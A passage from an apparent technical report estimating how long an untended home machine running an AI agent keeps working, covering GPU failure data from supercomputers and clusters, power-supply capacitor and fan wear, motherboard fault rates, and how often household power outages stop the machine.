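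A double-bit error is a memory fault in which two bits in the same piece of data flip from 0 to 1 or back. Titan's GPUs stored extra check bits alongside their data, so the hardware could correct a single flipped bit. It could detect a double-bit error but not correct it, and the program usually crashed. In an off-the-bus failure, the main processor loses contact with the GPU. On Titan, both were typical signs of a failing resistor on the GPU's circuit board, and both often led to a replacement.

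Min and colleagues do not give the total running time of the 19,319 GPUs, but the rest of the record sets a lower limit on their failure rate. The system had 18,688 places for GPUs and operated for just under seven years, so the older units ran for at most about 131,000 GPU-years in total. Dividing 4,220 failures by that figure gives 3.2 percent a year. The rate was 4.4 percent if the units averaged five years of service, and 5.5 percent if they averaged four.

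The failures came late. Off-the-bus failures peaked at an age of around three and a half years, as did an early group of the double-bit errors. Min and colleagues modeled them with the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rate is proportional to a power of the unit's age t:

h(t) ∝ t^(β − 1).

If β is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if β is larger, the rate rises with age. The estimated β for off-the-bus failures was about 5, which means the hazard rate rose with the fourth power of age. A four-year-old GPU was therefore about 16 times as likely to fail this way in the next month as a two-year-old one. For the early group of double-bit errors, β was about 7, and the hazard rate rose more than fiftyfold between the ages of two and four. An estimate based only on the first two years would have predicted that Titan's GPUs would last for decades.

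Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a short summary of the research, explains that GPUs began failing in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their boards. Silver sulfide forms when silver reacts with sulfur compounds, which ordinary air contains in small amounts. This cheap resistor was on thousands of boards, and its corrosion caused a wave of failures that nobody had expected.

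The GPUs that Oak Ridge installed from 2016 onward failed much less often. Titan used more than 30,000 GPUs in total, so over 10,000 belonged to this newer batch, and only a few of them failed. Min and colleagues left them out of the analysis, partly because most cabinets had no failures among them. However, none of the newer GPUs was much more than three and a half years old when Titan shut down, and the older ones had failed most at that age. The newer GPUs' lower failure rate may therefore be partly due to their age.

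The replacement program also means the 22 percent understates how many older GPUs would have failed if Oak Ridge had left them alone. Oak Ridge installed more than 10,000 new units, but only 4,220 old ones had failed, so it probably removed thousands that still worked. In an abandoned machine, those GPUs would have stayed in place with the same resistors.

Heat shortened the GPUs' lives. Each of Titan's cabinets held three cages of GPUs stacked above a cooling unit (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*). Min and colleagues found that GPUs in the top cage failed sooner than those in the lower two, and that height affected off-the-bus failures more than memory errors. GPUs in the row of cabinets near a wall also tended to have shorter lives than those near open space, possibly because heat escaped less easily there.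 Oak Ridge also found a strong link between use and lifespan, with GPUs failing sooner in places where the scheduling software kept them busier by fitting extra jobs into gaps.

Titan's failure rate doesn't transfer directly to home cards, which have different boards and may have no comparable defect. But their owners can't rule one out. If a popular card had such a defect, it could go unnoticed for three years, and machines that had seemed very reliable would then fail within a year or two of one another.

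### Errors and dead cards

Modern data-center GPUs have frequent errors, but few of them end a card's life. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer that uses two generations of Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the newer H100. The GPU-years and rates in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
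| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| GPU-years | 1,099 | 243 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Critical errors per GPU-year | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per 100 GPU-years | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The average A100 had a critical error about once a month, but Delta's staff replaced less than 1 percent of these GPUs over two and a half years. Because there were so few replacements, the annual replacement rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.1 to 0.9 percent for the A100 and 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100.

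Faulty software can cause many of the errors. The largest category, with 8,863 errors on the A100s and 1,737 on the H100s, involved the unit that manages access to memory. These errors occur when a program tries to use memory it shouldn't, or when the driver or the hardware has a bug. Another 1,922 errors on the A100s affected the links between GPUs, which a home machine with one card does not have.

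A further 3,857 errors on the A100s came from a small processor on the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work. Almost all of these left the GPU unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the computer. Delta's staff watched for such errors, but nobody would be watching an abandoned machine. If the owner had set up a watchdog (a timer or program that reboots a computer when it stops responding), the same error at home would only interrupt the model. Without one, the model would stay down until something else, perhaps a power cut, restarted the machine.

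A home agent's graphics card should hang this way less often than the A100s at Delta, where staff associated the hangs with heavy machine-learning benchmarks. The H100s had only three such hangs, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to better drivers. Estimates of hardware lifespan can leave these hangs out, but on a poorly configured machine one could stop the agent years before the card wears out.

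Rebooting could not fix the GPUs that Delta replaced. The four A100s no longer started, and the two H100s had memory errors that they could not repair. Both types of GPU can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one, but some H100s ran out of spares. Consumer cards generally lack this feature, so a bad patch of memory on a home card could corrupt the model's output or crash it repeatedly, even though the card still appeared to work.

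Delta's failure rates are probably lower than a busy home card's. Its GPUs are liquid-cooled and averaged 40 °C (A100) and 37 °C (H100), with maximums just under 50 °C, whereas an air-cooled card in a desktop commonly reaches 60 to 80 °C under load. Delta's staff had also tested the system and replaced bad hardware before opening it to users. Errors were about ten times as frequent during that preparation as afterward. Cui and colleagues found no clear rise or fall in the hazard rate for errors during regular use. But the A100 records end after two and a half years, and Titan's older GPUs had not reached their peak failure rate by that age.

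Meta's training of the Llama 3 language model, which the company described in 2024, gives a much higher rate. 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports that the cluster of 16,384 GPUs had 419 failures in 54 days, half of them caused by GPUs or their memory. That is about 210 GPU failures in 2,424 GPU-years (16,384 × 54 / 365), or 8.7 percent a year. If every GPU failure had permanently disabled a card, half the cards would have been lost within eight years at that rate.

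The 210 were interruptions to a training job that used all the GPUs together, so one fault anywhere could stop it, even one that a reset would clear. Most of them probably didn't involve a dead card. Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors at a similar rate, 24 in 243 GPU-years, and only two of those GPUs needed replacing. Training also keeps GPUs close to full load day and night. Meta's figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how often fairly new cards die.

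### What ages a card at home

Running an agent usually puts much less load on a card than training does. Between requests, the model can stay in the card's memory while the chip idles at a few tens of watts, compared with several hundred at full load. An agent that handles messages and a few daily tasks may need the card for only an hour or two a day, though one that works on long projects around the clock would load it more like a training job.

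The Arrhenius model gives a rough estimate of how much a light load slows aging. With the activation energy from the earlier example, 0.5 electron volts, parts age about five times as fast at 70 °C as at 40 °C. A card that spends two hours a day at 70 °C and the rest at 40 °C would age at roughly a quarter of the rate of one always at 70 °C. The model suits processes such as the corrosion on Titan, which continues even while a card is idle.

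Repeated heating and cooling can also crack solder joints. The chip and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the joints between them until some of them crack. Cui and colleagues report that loose connections and contacts damaged by temperature cycles often cause off-the-bus errors, which occurred ten times on Delta's A100s.

Engineers often estimate solder fatigue with the Coffin–Manson relation. The number of temperature cycles a joint survives is proportional to (ΔT)^(−n), where ΔT is the temperature swing and n is about 2 for many solders, so halving the swing roughly quadruples the number of cycles.

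Under this relation, an agent that often wakes the card could wear its solder more than daily gaming would. As an invented example, suppose a gaming card warms by 40 °C once a day and an agent's card warms by 10 °C every half hour. Each 10 °C swing does one-sixteenth as much damage as the 40 °C swing, but there are 48 a day, so the agent's card accumulates three times as much fatigue. If it warmed by only 5 °C each time, it would accumulate a quarter less than the gaming card. A training job that holds a GPU at a steady high temperature for weeks causes few such cycles, so a mostly idle load can wear the solder more than constant work does.

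The fans are the card's only moving parts. Many cards stop them when the chip is cool, which reduces bearing wear in a machine that mostly idles. If a fan seizes, the GPU lowers its clock speed to limit the heat and shuts down if that isn't enough. A card with one dead fan might therefore work for years with an agent that rarely uses it, but fail during a long task.

Thermal paste, which carries heat from the chip to the metal heatsink, can dry out or creep away from the chip over the years. The chip then runs hotter under the same load. An owner can replace the paste in less than an hour, but on an untended machine the problem only gets worse, especially as dust builds up.

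Power connectors are mainly a risk for cards that draw a lot of power. Some recent cards can draw up to 600 watts through a single small plug, and owners have reported melted plugs, often after the plug had not been pushed fully in. The heat in a poor contact is I²R, where I is the current and R is the contact's resistance, so a card drawing a tenth of its maximum power produces only about a hundredth as much heat there. A bad connection could go unnoticed while an agent's machine is idle, then fail when the model runs under heavy load for several hours.

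### The dispute over service life

Investors and technology companies disagree about how many years data-center GPUs last. Large cloud companies have generally spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that this was too long for equipment that Nvidia supersedes every two or three years. If he is right, the companies have overstated their profits.

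This dispute is mainly about how long a GPU earns enough to justify its space and electricity, which can be much shorter than the time it works. A cloud company may scrap a healthy GPU because a newer one does the same work for less, but nobody makes that comparison for an abandoned agent. Titan shut down after nearly seven years, although more than three-quarters of its older GPUs had no recorded failure. A three-year accounting life therefore doesn't justify assuming a hazard rate of 33 percent a year. A six-year accounting life also doesn't prove that the cards will last six years, because companies can replace the ones that fail.

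### A range for home cards

Most of the evidence fits a hazard rate of 1 to 5 percent a year for a card's first five years. The low end is close to the rate derived from Puget's 2024 figures and above both of Delta's replacement rates. The high end is near the average for Titan's older GPUs, which had a serious defect. A reasonable middle estimate is 2 percent, about double the Puget rate, to allow for continuous running, warmer rooms and cheaper cards.

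The failure rates for the next five years are largely guesswork. They should be higher, since fans, thermal paste and solder all deteriorate, but only Titan provides much data on GPUs older than about three years.

| Estimate | Hazard rate, years 0–5 | Hazard rate, years 5–10 | Working after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 2% | 95% | 86% |
| Middle | 2% | 5% | 90% | 70% |
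| Pessimistic | 5% | 10% | 78% | 47% |

The median life is about nine years in the pessimistic case. In the middle case it would be about 17 years if the hazard rate stayed at 5 percent after the tenth year, but a steeper rise, like Titan's, would make it much shorter. These estimates treat the hazard rate as constant within each five-year period, so they leave out defects that cause failures at a particular age.

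The ages in the table are those of the card, which may be older than the machine. Under the middle estimate, a card that was two years old when its owner disappeared has an 85 percent chance of lasting another five years. For a card that was already five years old, such as a used one bought for a cheap local-model machine, the chance is 78 percent. If one large model is split across several cards and needs all of them, their hazard rates add together. Under the same estimate, two new cards have an 82 percent chance of both lasting five years.

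### What happens when the card fails

A local-model agent can sometimes survive the loss of its card, because some programs can run a model on the main processor, provided that it fits in the computer's main memory. The agent then continues much more slowly. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the computer typically has to read the whole model from memory, so its maximum speed is

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / size of the model.

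A fast graphics card can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, while an ordinary desktop processor manages about 80. This limits a 10-gigabyte model to about 100 tokens per second on the card and 8 on the processor. A 500-token reply would take at least five seconds on the card and a minute on the processor. Models that use only part of their contents for each token slow down less on the processor. Reading a long document or conversation can slow down even more, because it depends more on how fast the chip calculates. An agent that sends one summary a day might still do its job, but one whose tasks have time limits could fail at most of them.

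The switch to the processor also has to happen without help. Some model programs use the processor automatically if they find no working card, while others stop with an error. The computer may not start without a graphics card if its processor has no built-in graphics, and a short circuit in the card can keep the power supply from switching on. Either problem ends the agent's run, even if the model could have run on the processor.

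An agent that uses a remote model can keep running after a graphics card fails, unless its host is something like an old gaming PC that won't start without a working card. A Mac mini has no separate graphics card, but a fault in the chip that combines its processor and graphics would stop the agent whether its model runs locally or remotely.

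## Power supplies, fans and motherboards

Every machine that runs an agent needs a motherboard, a processor, memory and a power supply, and most have at least one fan. The power supply turns alternating current from the wall into the steady low voltages the other parts use. It usually contains aluminum electrolytic capacitors, which dry out with age. The chip maker ROHM says that these capacitors have relatively short lives, while chips normally outlast the equipment they are in.

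### Why power supplies wear out

A capacitor smooths the power supply's output by storing electric charge and releasing it. In an aluminum electrolytic capacitor, a liquid called the electrolyte carries part of the current. According to Nippon Chemi-Con's *Lifetime of Aluminum Electrolytic Capacitors*, this liquid slowly escapes through the rubber seal, so the capacitor holds less charge and loses more energy as heat. Puhane (2018) points out in *Expected Lifetime of Aluminum Electrolytic and Aluminum Polymer Capacitor* that the extra heat then speeds up the aging.

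Engineers commonly estimate a capacitor's life with a simplified version of the Arrhenius model, in which life doubles for every 10 °C of cooling:

L = L0 × 2^((T0 − T)/10).

L0 is the rated life at the maximum temperature T0, and T is the actual temperature around the capacitor. A capacitor rated for 2,000 hours at 105 °C runs 50 degrees cooler at 55 °C, so its life doubles five times, to 64,000 hours, or 7.3 years of continuous running. At 65 °C it lasts 32,000 hours, or 3.7 years.

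Ratings vary widely. Power Systems Design gives a range from one or two thousand hours to ten thousand or more, usually at 105 °C. The formula gives these lifespans for a machine that never switches off:

| Rated life at 105 °C | Life at 55 °C | Life at 65 °C | Life at 75 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 7.3 years | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 5,000 hours | over 15 years | 9.1 years | 4.6 years |
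| 10,000 hours | over 15 years | over 15 years | 9.1 years |

Nippon Chemi-Con tells customers to treat any calculated capacitor lifetime above 15 years as 15 years, and to enter 40 °C in the calculation even if the capacitor is cooler. The company has no test data for lower temperatures, and the rubber seal deteriorates over such long periods. Puhane gives the usual ceiling as 13 to 15 years.

The formula can also overestimate a capacitor's life within that limit, because the current flowing in and out of the capacitor heats its core. Rubycon (2010) reports that this heating shortens life more than the Arrhenius model predicts. Life doubles with every 7 to 10 °C of cooling if the core is 10 °C hotter than its surroundings, and with every 4 to 6 °C if it is 20 °C hotter. A supply that powers a busy graphics card therefore ages faster than the same supply in a machine that uses a remote model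 and draws a few dozen watts.

Polymer capacitors, which use a solid conductor, age much more slowly in a cool machine. By Puhane's formula, their life increases tenfold for every 20 °C of cooling, so one rated for 2,000 hours would last about 22 years at 65 °C, though the ceiling of 13 to 15 years applies to them too. Many motherboards use polymer capacitors, but power supplies generally still need some with a liquid electrolyte.

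A capacitor at the end of its calculated life may still work. According to Power Systems Design, "end of life" usually means that the capacitor's electrical properties have drifted outside its data sheet limits. A power supply with some design margin can tolerate that for a while. The first symptoms are often crashes under heavy load, or a supply that runs once it is on but won't start from cold. A lightly loaded agent could therefore run on such a supply for a long time, then fail to restart after a power cut.

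### Warranties and field records

Warranties on good power supplies are longer than the lifetime the formula predicts for cheap capacitors. In *Seasonic Extends VERTEX Series Power Supply Warranty to 12 Years*, AleksandarK describes ten years as the industry standard and reports that Seasonic now offers as much as 12 on one product line. Twelve years of continuous running is about 105,000 hours. By the formula, a 2,000-hour capacitor would have to stay below about 48 °C to last that long, while a 5,000-hour capacitor could run at 61 °C. The warranty is therefore consistent with the formula if the supply has good capacitors and decent cooling.

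A 12-year warranty on a power supply doesn't show that most units would last that long in an agent's machine. A PC that is on for four hours a day runs for 14,600 hours in ten years, and an agent's machine, running continuously, reaches that total in 20 months. Many owners also replace the PC or lose the receipt before the warranty ends, so a manufacturer can offer a long warranty without expecting every supply to survive it.

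In field records, few power supplies fail in their first years. Puget Systems' 2025 report gives a failure rate of 0.47 percent for Super Flower power supplies, or 0.24 percent counting only those that failed after reaching customers. None of the more than 200 small Corsair supplies Puget sold had failed, but that is too few to rule out a true rate of 1 percent. Like Puget's figures for graphics cards, these are mostly for young parts and aren't annual rates.

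The Swiss online retailer Galaxus publishes the share of products that develop a defect within 24 months of purchase. Its product page *be quiet! Power Zone 2* lists rates of 0.4 to 1.1 percent for the five best power-supply brands, or roughly 0.2 to 0.55 percent a year. The list omits the worse brands, and some buyers of a cheap supply probably throw it away without making a claim. Most home PCs also run for only part of the day, so the rate for supplies in always-on machines could be two or three times as high.

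Data centers run their machines continuously, but their records on power supplies are harder to convert into a rate. *What Can We Learn from Four Years of Data Center Hardware Failures?* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2017) sorts more than 290,000 repair tickets by part. Hard drives accounted for 81.84 percent of the tickets and power for 1.74 percent, a ratio of 47 to 1. If each server had ten drives, each failing at a rate of 1.5 percent a year (invented figures), power failures would come to about 0.3 percent a year per server.

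*The GRID and the Linux Farm at the RCF*, a much older record, reports a higher rate of 0.0052 hardware failures per machine per month, or 6.2 percent a year, across 1,097 servers. Most of the failures were in disks and power supplies. The servers had processors of 450 megahertz to 2.4 gigahertz, so they are a poor guide to current hardware.

These records are consistent with a low hazard rate for the first few years, but none of them tests the formula at the later ages, when it predicts a steep rise. The formula is the main reason to expect that rise.

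### Fans, dust and hot rooms

Fans fail mostly because their bearings wear or the lubricant dries up. Galaxus found that products with moving parts are more likely to lead to warranty claims. Manufacturers often state a fan's life as L10, the time by which a tenth of the fans have failed. A cheap fan might have an L10 of 30,000 hours (3.4 years) and a better one 60,000 hours (6.8 years). These figures are usually for a specified temperature and are often calculated from shorter, hotter tests.

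The median life is longer than L10, by an amount that depends on how sharply the hazard rate rises. In the Weibull distribution, which Min and colleagues used for Titan's GPUs, the ratio is

median / L10 = (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9)^(1/β) ≈ 6.6^(1/β).

With β = 3, a plausible value for a wearing part, the median life is 1.9 times L10. Half of the cheap fans would then fail within 6.4 years, and half of the better ones within 12.8. A desktop with three of the better fans has a 27 percent chance of losing at least one by 6.8 years, since 0.9³ is 0.73.

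A dead fan often does not stop the agent. A processor usually throttles, or lowers its clock speed, at around 100 °C, and an overheated graphics card also throttles. An agent that mostly waits for a hosted model to reply might hardly slow down. If throttling isn't enough and the computer shuts down, many PCs stay off until somebody presses the power button. Setting the firmware to start the machine after a power cut doesn't help these PCs, because the power was never cut. The fan inside a power supply matters more than a case fan because the capacitors it cools age faster without it.

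Dust has a similar effect but builds up gradually. It clogs filters and the gaps between a heatsink's fins, which reduces airflow, so the fans spin faster and wear out sooner. An owner can clean a PC in ten minutes, but dust in an untended one keeps accumulating, particularly if the PC sits on carpet or a pet lives in the house. A closed, empty house has less new dust than an occupied one.

An empty house may also have no heating or air conditioning. Suppose a desktop's capacitors stay 33 °C warmer than the room, so they run at 55 °C when the room is at 22 °C. In summer with the windows shut, the room might reach 37 °C, and the capacitors would age 2^1.5, or 2.8, times as fast. In an unheated winter at 12 °C, they would age half as fast. Over a year with three months of each and six months at 22 °C, the room averages only about 23 °C, but the capacitors age a third faster than at a steady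 22 °C. This is because the aging rate rises exponentially with temperature, so the hot months add more aging than the cold months prevent. The 7.3 years calculated for a 2,000-hour capacitor becomes 5.5.

### Processors, memory and motherboards

*Cycles, Cells and Platters* (Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan, 2011) is the largest study of hardware faults in home computers. It used status and crash reports that about 950,000 consumer PCs running Windows sent to Microsoft over eight months in 2008. Most crashes could come from either hardware or software, so the study counted only three kinds that almost certainly came from hardware: internal errors reported by the processor, single flipped bits in the memory holding the operating system's code, and failures to read disk data that Windows could not continue without.

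The following chances are for the 124,591 PCs that ran for at least 30 days in total during the study.

| Source of the crash | At least one crash | A second, after one | A third, after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and its support chips | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2.9 | 1 in 1.7 |
| Memory | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 2.0 |
| Disk | 1 in 270 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 1.7 |

The memory figure is too low because the study could detect errors only in the operating system's code, which filled about 1.5 percent of the average PC's memory.

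In the study, the mean running time before a failure was 6.56 years, but after one failure, the mean time to the next was 13.5 days. Nightingale and colleagues concluded that a constant hazard rate does not describe these crashes well. A minority of machines have a lasting defect that causes repeated crashes, and the rest rarely crash. Among PCs with repeated memory crashes, 79 percent had at least two in which the same bit flipped at the same address, which suggests a damaged chip.

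Most of these crashes would only interrupt an untended agent, because Windows normally restarts after a crash and a properly configured agent restarts with it. The study could not count terminal failures, because a PC that never starts again can't send a report. Repeated crashes could still stop an agent for good if a restart failed, perhaps because of a damaged file. A machine that crashed every 13.5 days would restart 27 times a year. If each restart had a 1 percent chance of failing (an invented figure), the agent would have a 24 percent chance of stopping for good within the year. On a tended machine, the owner would replace the bad memory module after the second or third crash.

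In the study, overclocking (running a processor faster than its rated speed) raised the chance of a processor crash from 1 in 400 to 1 in 21 for one manufacturer's chips. That is a concern for old gaming PCs that now run agents. Laptops were 25 to 60 percent less likely to crash than desktops, which is mildly encouraging for mini PCs, since many use laptop processors and memory. Older PCs had more disk crashes, while newer ones had more processor crashes. Nightingale and colleagues suggest that people rarely keep a processor long enough for it to wear out.

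The PCs in that study are now about 18 years old or older, and no later study of home computers on the same scale seems to exist. Newer research covers data centers, with mixed findings on aging. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found that among servers with the same number of processor cores, older ones generally had more memory failures. Data Center Frontier's *The Bathtub Curve and Data Center Equipment Reliability*, an industry article and so weaker evidence, reports that failures of processors and system boards stay almost flat for 10 to 15 years. The findings may differ because memory ages differently from processors and system boards.

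*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that processors wear out when they run beyond their rated life, and that faulty ones sometimes produce wrong results without crashing. An agent on such a processor could garble a file or send a wrong figure and keep running, which counts as survival under the definition used here.

Motherboard failures are more common than processor failures. Motherboards accounted for 0.57 percent of Wang and colleagues' tickets, and processors for 0.04 percent. Puget reports that 5 to 6 percent of its motherboards fail but that it catches more than three-quarters of those before delivery, so at most 1.5 percent fail with customers. Its rates for the two main families of consumer processor were about 2.5 percent, but these include chips that failed its own tests. Its rate for Kingston desktop memory modules was 0.15 percent.

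Galaxus reports higher defect rates for motherboards than for complete PCs, even though every PC contains a motherboard. Galaxus' *ASUS ROG Strix B860-G Gaming WiFi* gives the five best motherboard brands defect rates of 2.4 to 2.9 percent within 24 months. Galaxus' *Apple Mac mini 2024* gives complete PCs from Apple a rate of 0.5 percent, Dell 0.7 percent, and Lenovo and Minix 1.1 percent. The most likely explanation is that people who buy a motherboard separately install it themselves, and some damage it or blame it for another part's fault, whereas a PC manufacturer has already tested the board in a working machine. The lower figures are probably more accurate for an agent's computer, at least for big brands.

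Small brands can have much higher warranty claim rates. When Galaxus began publishing the figures, 6.4 percent of Medion PCs had led to a warranty claim within two years, compared with 0.8 percent of Apple's. Hämmerli (2023), in *These product groups generate the most warranty claims*, quotes a Galaxus manager as saying that smaller brands, especially gaming PC specialists, have more claims than high-volume manufacturers.

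### Four kinds of machine

The machines that people use for agents differ in which of these parts they have. The table describes typical designs, and individual models vary.

| | Desktop | Fanless mini PC | Mac mini | Single-board computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Internal, with its own fan | External adapter | Internal | External USB adapter |
| Other fans | Two or more | None | One | None, or one small fan |
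| Memory | Removable modules | Usually removable modules | In the same package as the processor | Fixed to the board |
| Usual boot drive | SSD or hard drive | SSD | SSD | microSD card |
| Likely to wear out first | Supply capacitors, fans | Adapter, capacitors in the hot case | Fan, supply capacitors | microSD card, adapter |

A desktop has the most parts that can wear out, but it also has the most room for air to circulate and can often lose a case fan without overheating. If the desktop only runs an agent that calls a remote model, its power supply works at a small fraction of its capacity and stays fairly cool.

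A fanless mini PC has no bearings to wear and draws in little dust. But its case serves as the heatsink, so the parts inside can run hotter than in a PC with a fan, and a shelf or a pile of papers on top makes this worse. It also depends on an external adapter, a sealed plastic box with capacitors inside. An owner can replace a failed adapter for a few dollars, but an untended agent has nobody to do this, so the failure stops it as permanently as a dead motherboard would. Galaxus's rate for Minix, which specializes in small PCs, is the same as Lenovo's, so the retail figures are no evidence that small machines are more reliable.

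The Mac mini has only one fan to cool everything, but its chip uses little power when idle and Apple's defect rate is among the lowest. Its memory can't be replaced, which doesn't matter for a machine that nobody will repair. A single-board computer has the fewest parts and produces the least heat. Its weak points are its microSD card and power adapter, and with an SSD and a good adapter it could plausibly outlast the other three.

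### A range for these parts

The following hazard rates cover only faults that would stop an agent for good, and exclude the drive and the graphics card. They are judgments based on the records above. The low estimate for the first five years allows for continuous running, so it is higher than Galaxus's rates for complete PCs from big brands, which work out at about 0.25 to 0.55 percent a year. The high estimate assumes cheap parts in a hot or dusty place. The rates for fans are lower than those implied by L10 because many machines keep working after a fan fails.

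| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply, years 0–5 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Motherboard, processor and memory, years 0–5 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Fans, years 0–5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| All these parts, years 0–5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| All these parts, years 5–10 | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Working after 5 years | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| Working after 10 years | 86% | 67% | 37% |

The rates for the second five years are based on the capacitor formula and the fan figures, because the field records end too early. In an ordinary room, wear-out should start causing most of these failures at about seven to nine years. By then, a 2,000-hour capacitor at 55 °C or a 5,000-hour one at 65 °C reaches the end of its calculated life, and a tenth of the better fans have already failed. This could happen at four or five years in a hot cupboard with a cheap power supply, and at 13 to 15 years in a cool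 machine with good capacitors.

The median life is about eight years in the high case. In the middle case it is nearly 15 years if the hazard rate stays at 6 percent after the tenth year, but the rate is more likely to double then, which makes the median about 12 years. For a machine that was already three years old when its owner disappeared, the middle estimate gives these parts an 80 percent chance of lasting another five years.

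## Power outages at home and whether the machine restarts

A power cut stops any home machine that has no backup battery, however reliable its parts are. The agent resumes only if the machine restarts and relaunches it automatically. The hazard from outages therefore depends on how often the power fails and on the restart failure probability, p, the chance that a given outage stops the agent permanently.

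### How often the power fails

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes two yearly averages for electricity customers. SAIDI is the total time the average customer spends without power, and SAIFI is the number of interruptions the average customer has. A utility calculates SAIFI by adding up the customers affected by each interruption and dividing the total by the number of customers it serves.

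According to EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), the average US customer had 1.5 interruptions in 2024 and spent 11 hours without power. Dividing 11 hours by 1.5 gives an average interruption of 7.3 hours. Major events, such as Hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton, caused nearly nine of the 11 hours. Major events averaged nearly four hours a year over the previous decade, and all other causes usually add about two hours a year.

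The number of outages matters more to an untended agent than their length, because the machine has to restart once whether the power was off for ten minutes or four days. States can rank differently on the two measures. South Carolina had the most time without power in 2024, nearly 53 hours per customer, mostly because of Hurricane Helene. Hawaii had the most interruptions, 4.4 per customer, but Utility Dive reports that they totaled less than ten hours. Customers in South Dakota and Massachusetts averaged less than one interruption and less than two hours without power.

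Major events add many hours without power but relatively few interruptions. EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* gives 513 minutes without power and 1.34 interruptions per customer for Michigan in 2022. Excluding major events, it gives 166 minutes and 1.02 interruptions, so these events caused two-thirds of the lost time but only a quarter of the interruptions. In Ohio, time without power rose by 69 percent from 2021 to 2022, while interruptions rose by 14 percent. A year of bad storms therefore affects an untended agent less than the lost hours suggest.

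Much of Europe has far less outage time. *Strengthening EU security of supply* (2025), from the EU energy regulators' agency ACER, gives an average of 1 hour 45 minutes for 2024. Germany's federal regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2025), reported 11.7 minutes for the same year and a ten-year average of 12.7. For 2025, the grid technology body VDE FNN put the German figure at 10.5 minutes, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German power cuts shrink to 10.5 minutes per customer* (2026).

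These national figures don't all cover the same outages. VDE FNN gives the United States 132 minutes, which probably leaves out major events, since it is close to EIA's two hours for a year without them. E-Control's *Kaum Ausfälle und Störungen der Strom- und Gasversorgung in Österreich* (2026), from the Austrian regulator, reports 16.62 minutes per customer in 2025 for unplanned outages alone. Grid operators there reported 14,869 interruptions longer than a second, and they had planned about 61 percent of them, usually to work on the network. Planned outages also shut off a PC, and although operators tell customers beforehand, the warning doesn't help if the customer has died.

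European reports give the duration of outages more often than their frequency. *Bei Stromstörungen sind die Wiener Netze auf Draht*, an article in the local Vienna newspaper Wiener Bezirksblatt, says that customers of the city's grid company have an outage about once every four years. Euronews (2025) reports almost two a year in Italy and around 13 in North Macedonia.

Parts of the United States also have very frequent outages. EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) reports about 17 interruptions per customer in 2025, all but one or two of them on ordinary days. Customers spent 36 hours without power on ordinary days and another 23 during major events, although no major hurricane hit the island directly that year.

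### What the averages leave out

SAIFI doesn't count very short interruptions. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Seven-Year Electric Service Reliability Statistics Summary* (2025) uses a separate index for interruptions of less than five minutes, which it calls "blinks". Many blinks come from reclosers, automatic switches on power lines. When a branch touches a line, the recloser cuts the power, waits briefly and reconnects it. If the branch has fallen clear, the power stays on.

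A PC can keep running through only a very short gap. During the gap, its power supply draws on energy stored in its largest capacitor, which lasts for a time

t = C(V₁² − V₂²) / 2P.

C is the capacitance, V₁ the normal voltage across the capacitor, V₂ the lowest voltage at which the supply still works, and P the power drawn. For example, a 400-microfarad capacitor that falls from 380 to 300 volts releases about 11 joules. That runs a desktop drawing 500 watts for 22 milliseconds, or one drawing 50 watts for about a fifth of a second. Reclosers often wait longer than that before restoring power, so a brief outage can switch off even a lightly loaded machine. The capacitor holds less charge as it ages, so an old power supply may cut out during a flicker that wouldn't have shut it off when it was new.

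Utilities' records of blinks are incomplete. Portland General Electric can log them only where substations have suitable monitoring equipment, and its main monitoring system covers about 80 percent of its circuits. Rural customers probably have more blinks. Idaho Power has only 8.9 customers per mile of line in Oregon, compared with Portland General Electric's 56.7, and has had the highest rate of momentary interruptions among the state's three investor-owned utilities for six years running. If a home had three blinks a year (a hypothetical figure) and 1.5 longer outages, its machine would have to restart 4.5 times a year, three times the number estimated from SAIFI.

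SAIFI also leaves out faults inside the home. A tripped circuit breaker cuts power to the machine until somebody resets it, so in an empty house, any trip on the agent's circuit ends the agent's run. If the breaker tripped once every 20 years on average, another made-up figure, that would add 5 percentage points to the machine's yearly hazard rate.

Outages are also unevenly distributed among homes. *J.D. Power*, a T&D World article about the consumer research company's surveys, reports that 55 percent of US customers had an outage in 2025. If outages struck every home at random at an average rate of 1.5 a year, about 78 percent of homes would have at least one. The difference may partly reflect a calmer year or outages that people slept through, but it is also consistent with some streets losing power repeatedly while others hardly ever do.

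Because some homes have more outages than others, more agents survive in the long run than the average outage rate suggests. Suppose each outage has a 20 percent chance of stopping a machine for good, and half of all homes have 0.5 outages a year while the other half have 2.5. Counting only outages, 34 percent of the machines would still be running after five years. If every home had the average of 1.5 outages a year, only 22 percent would.

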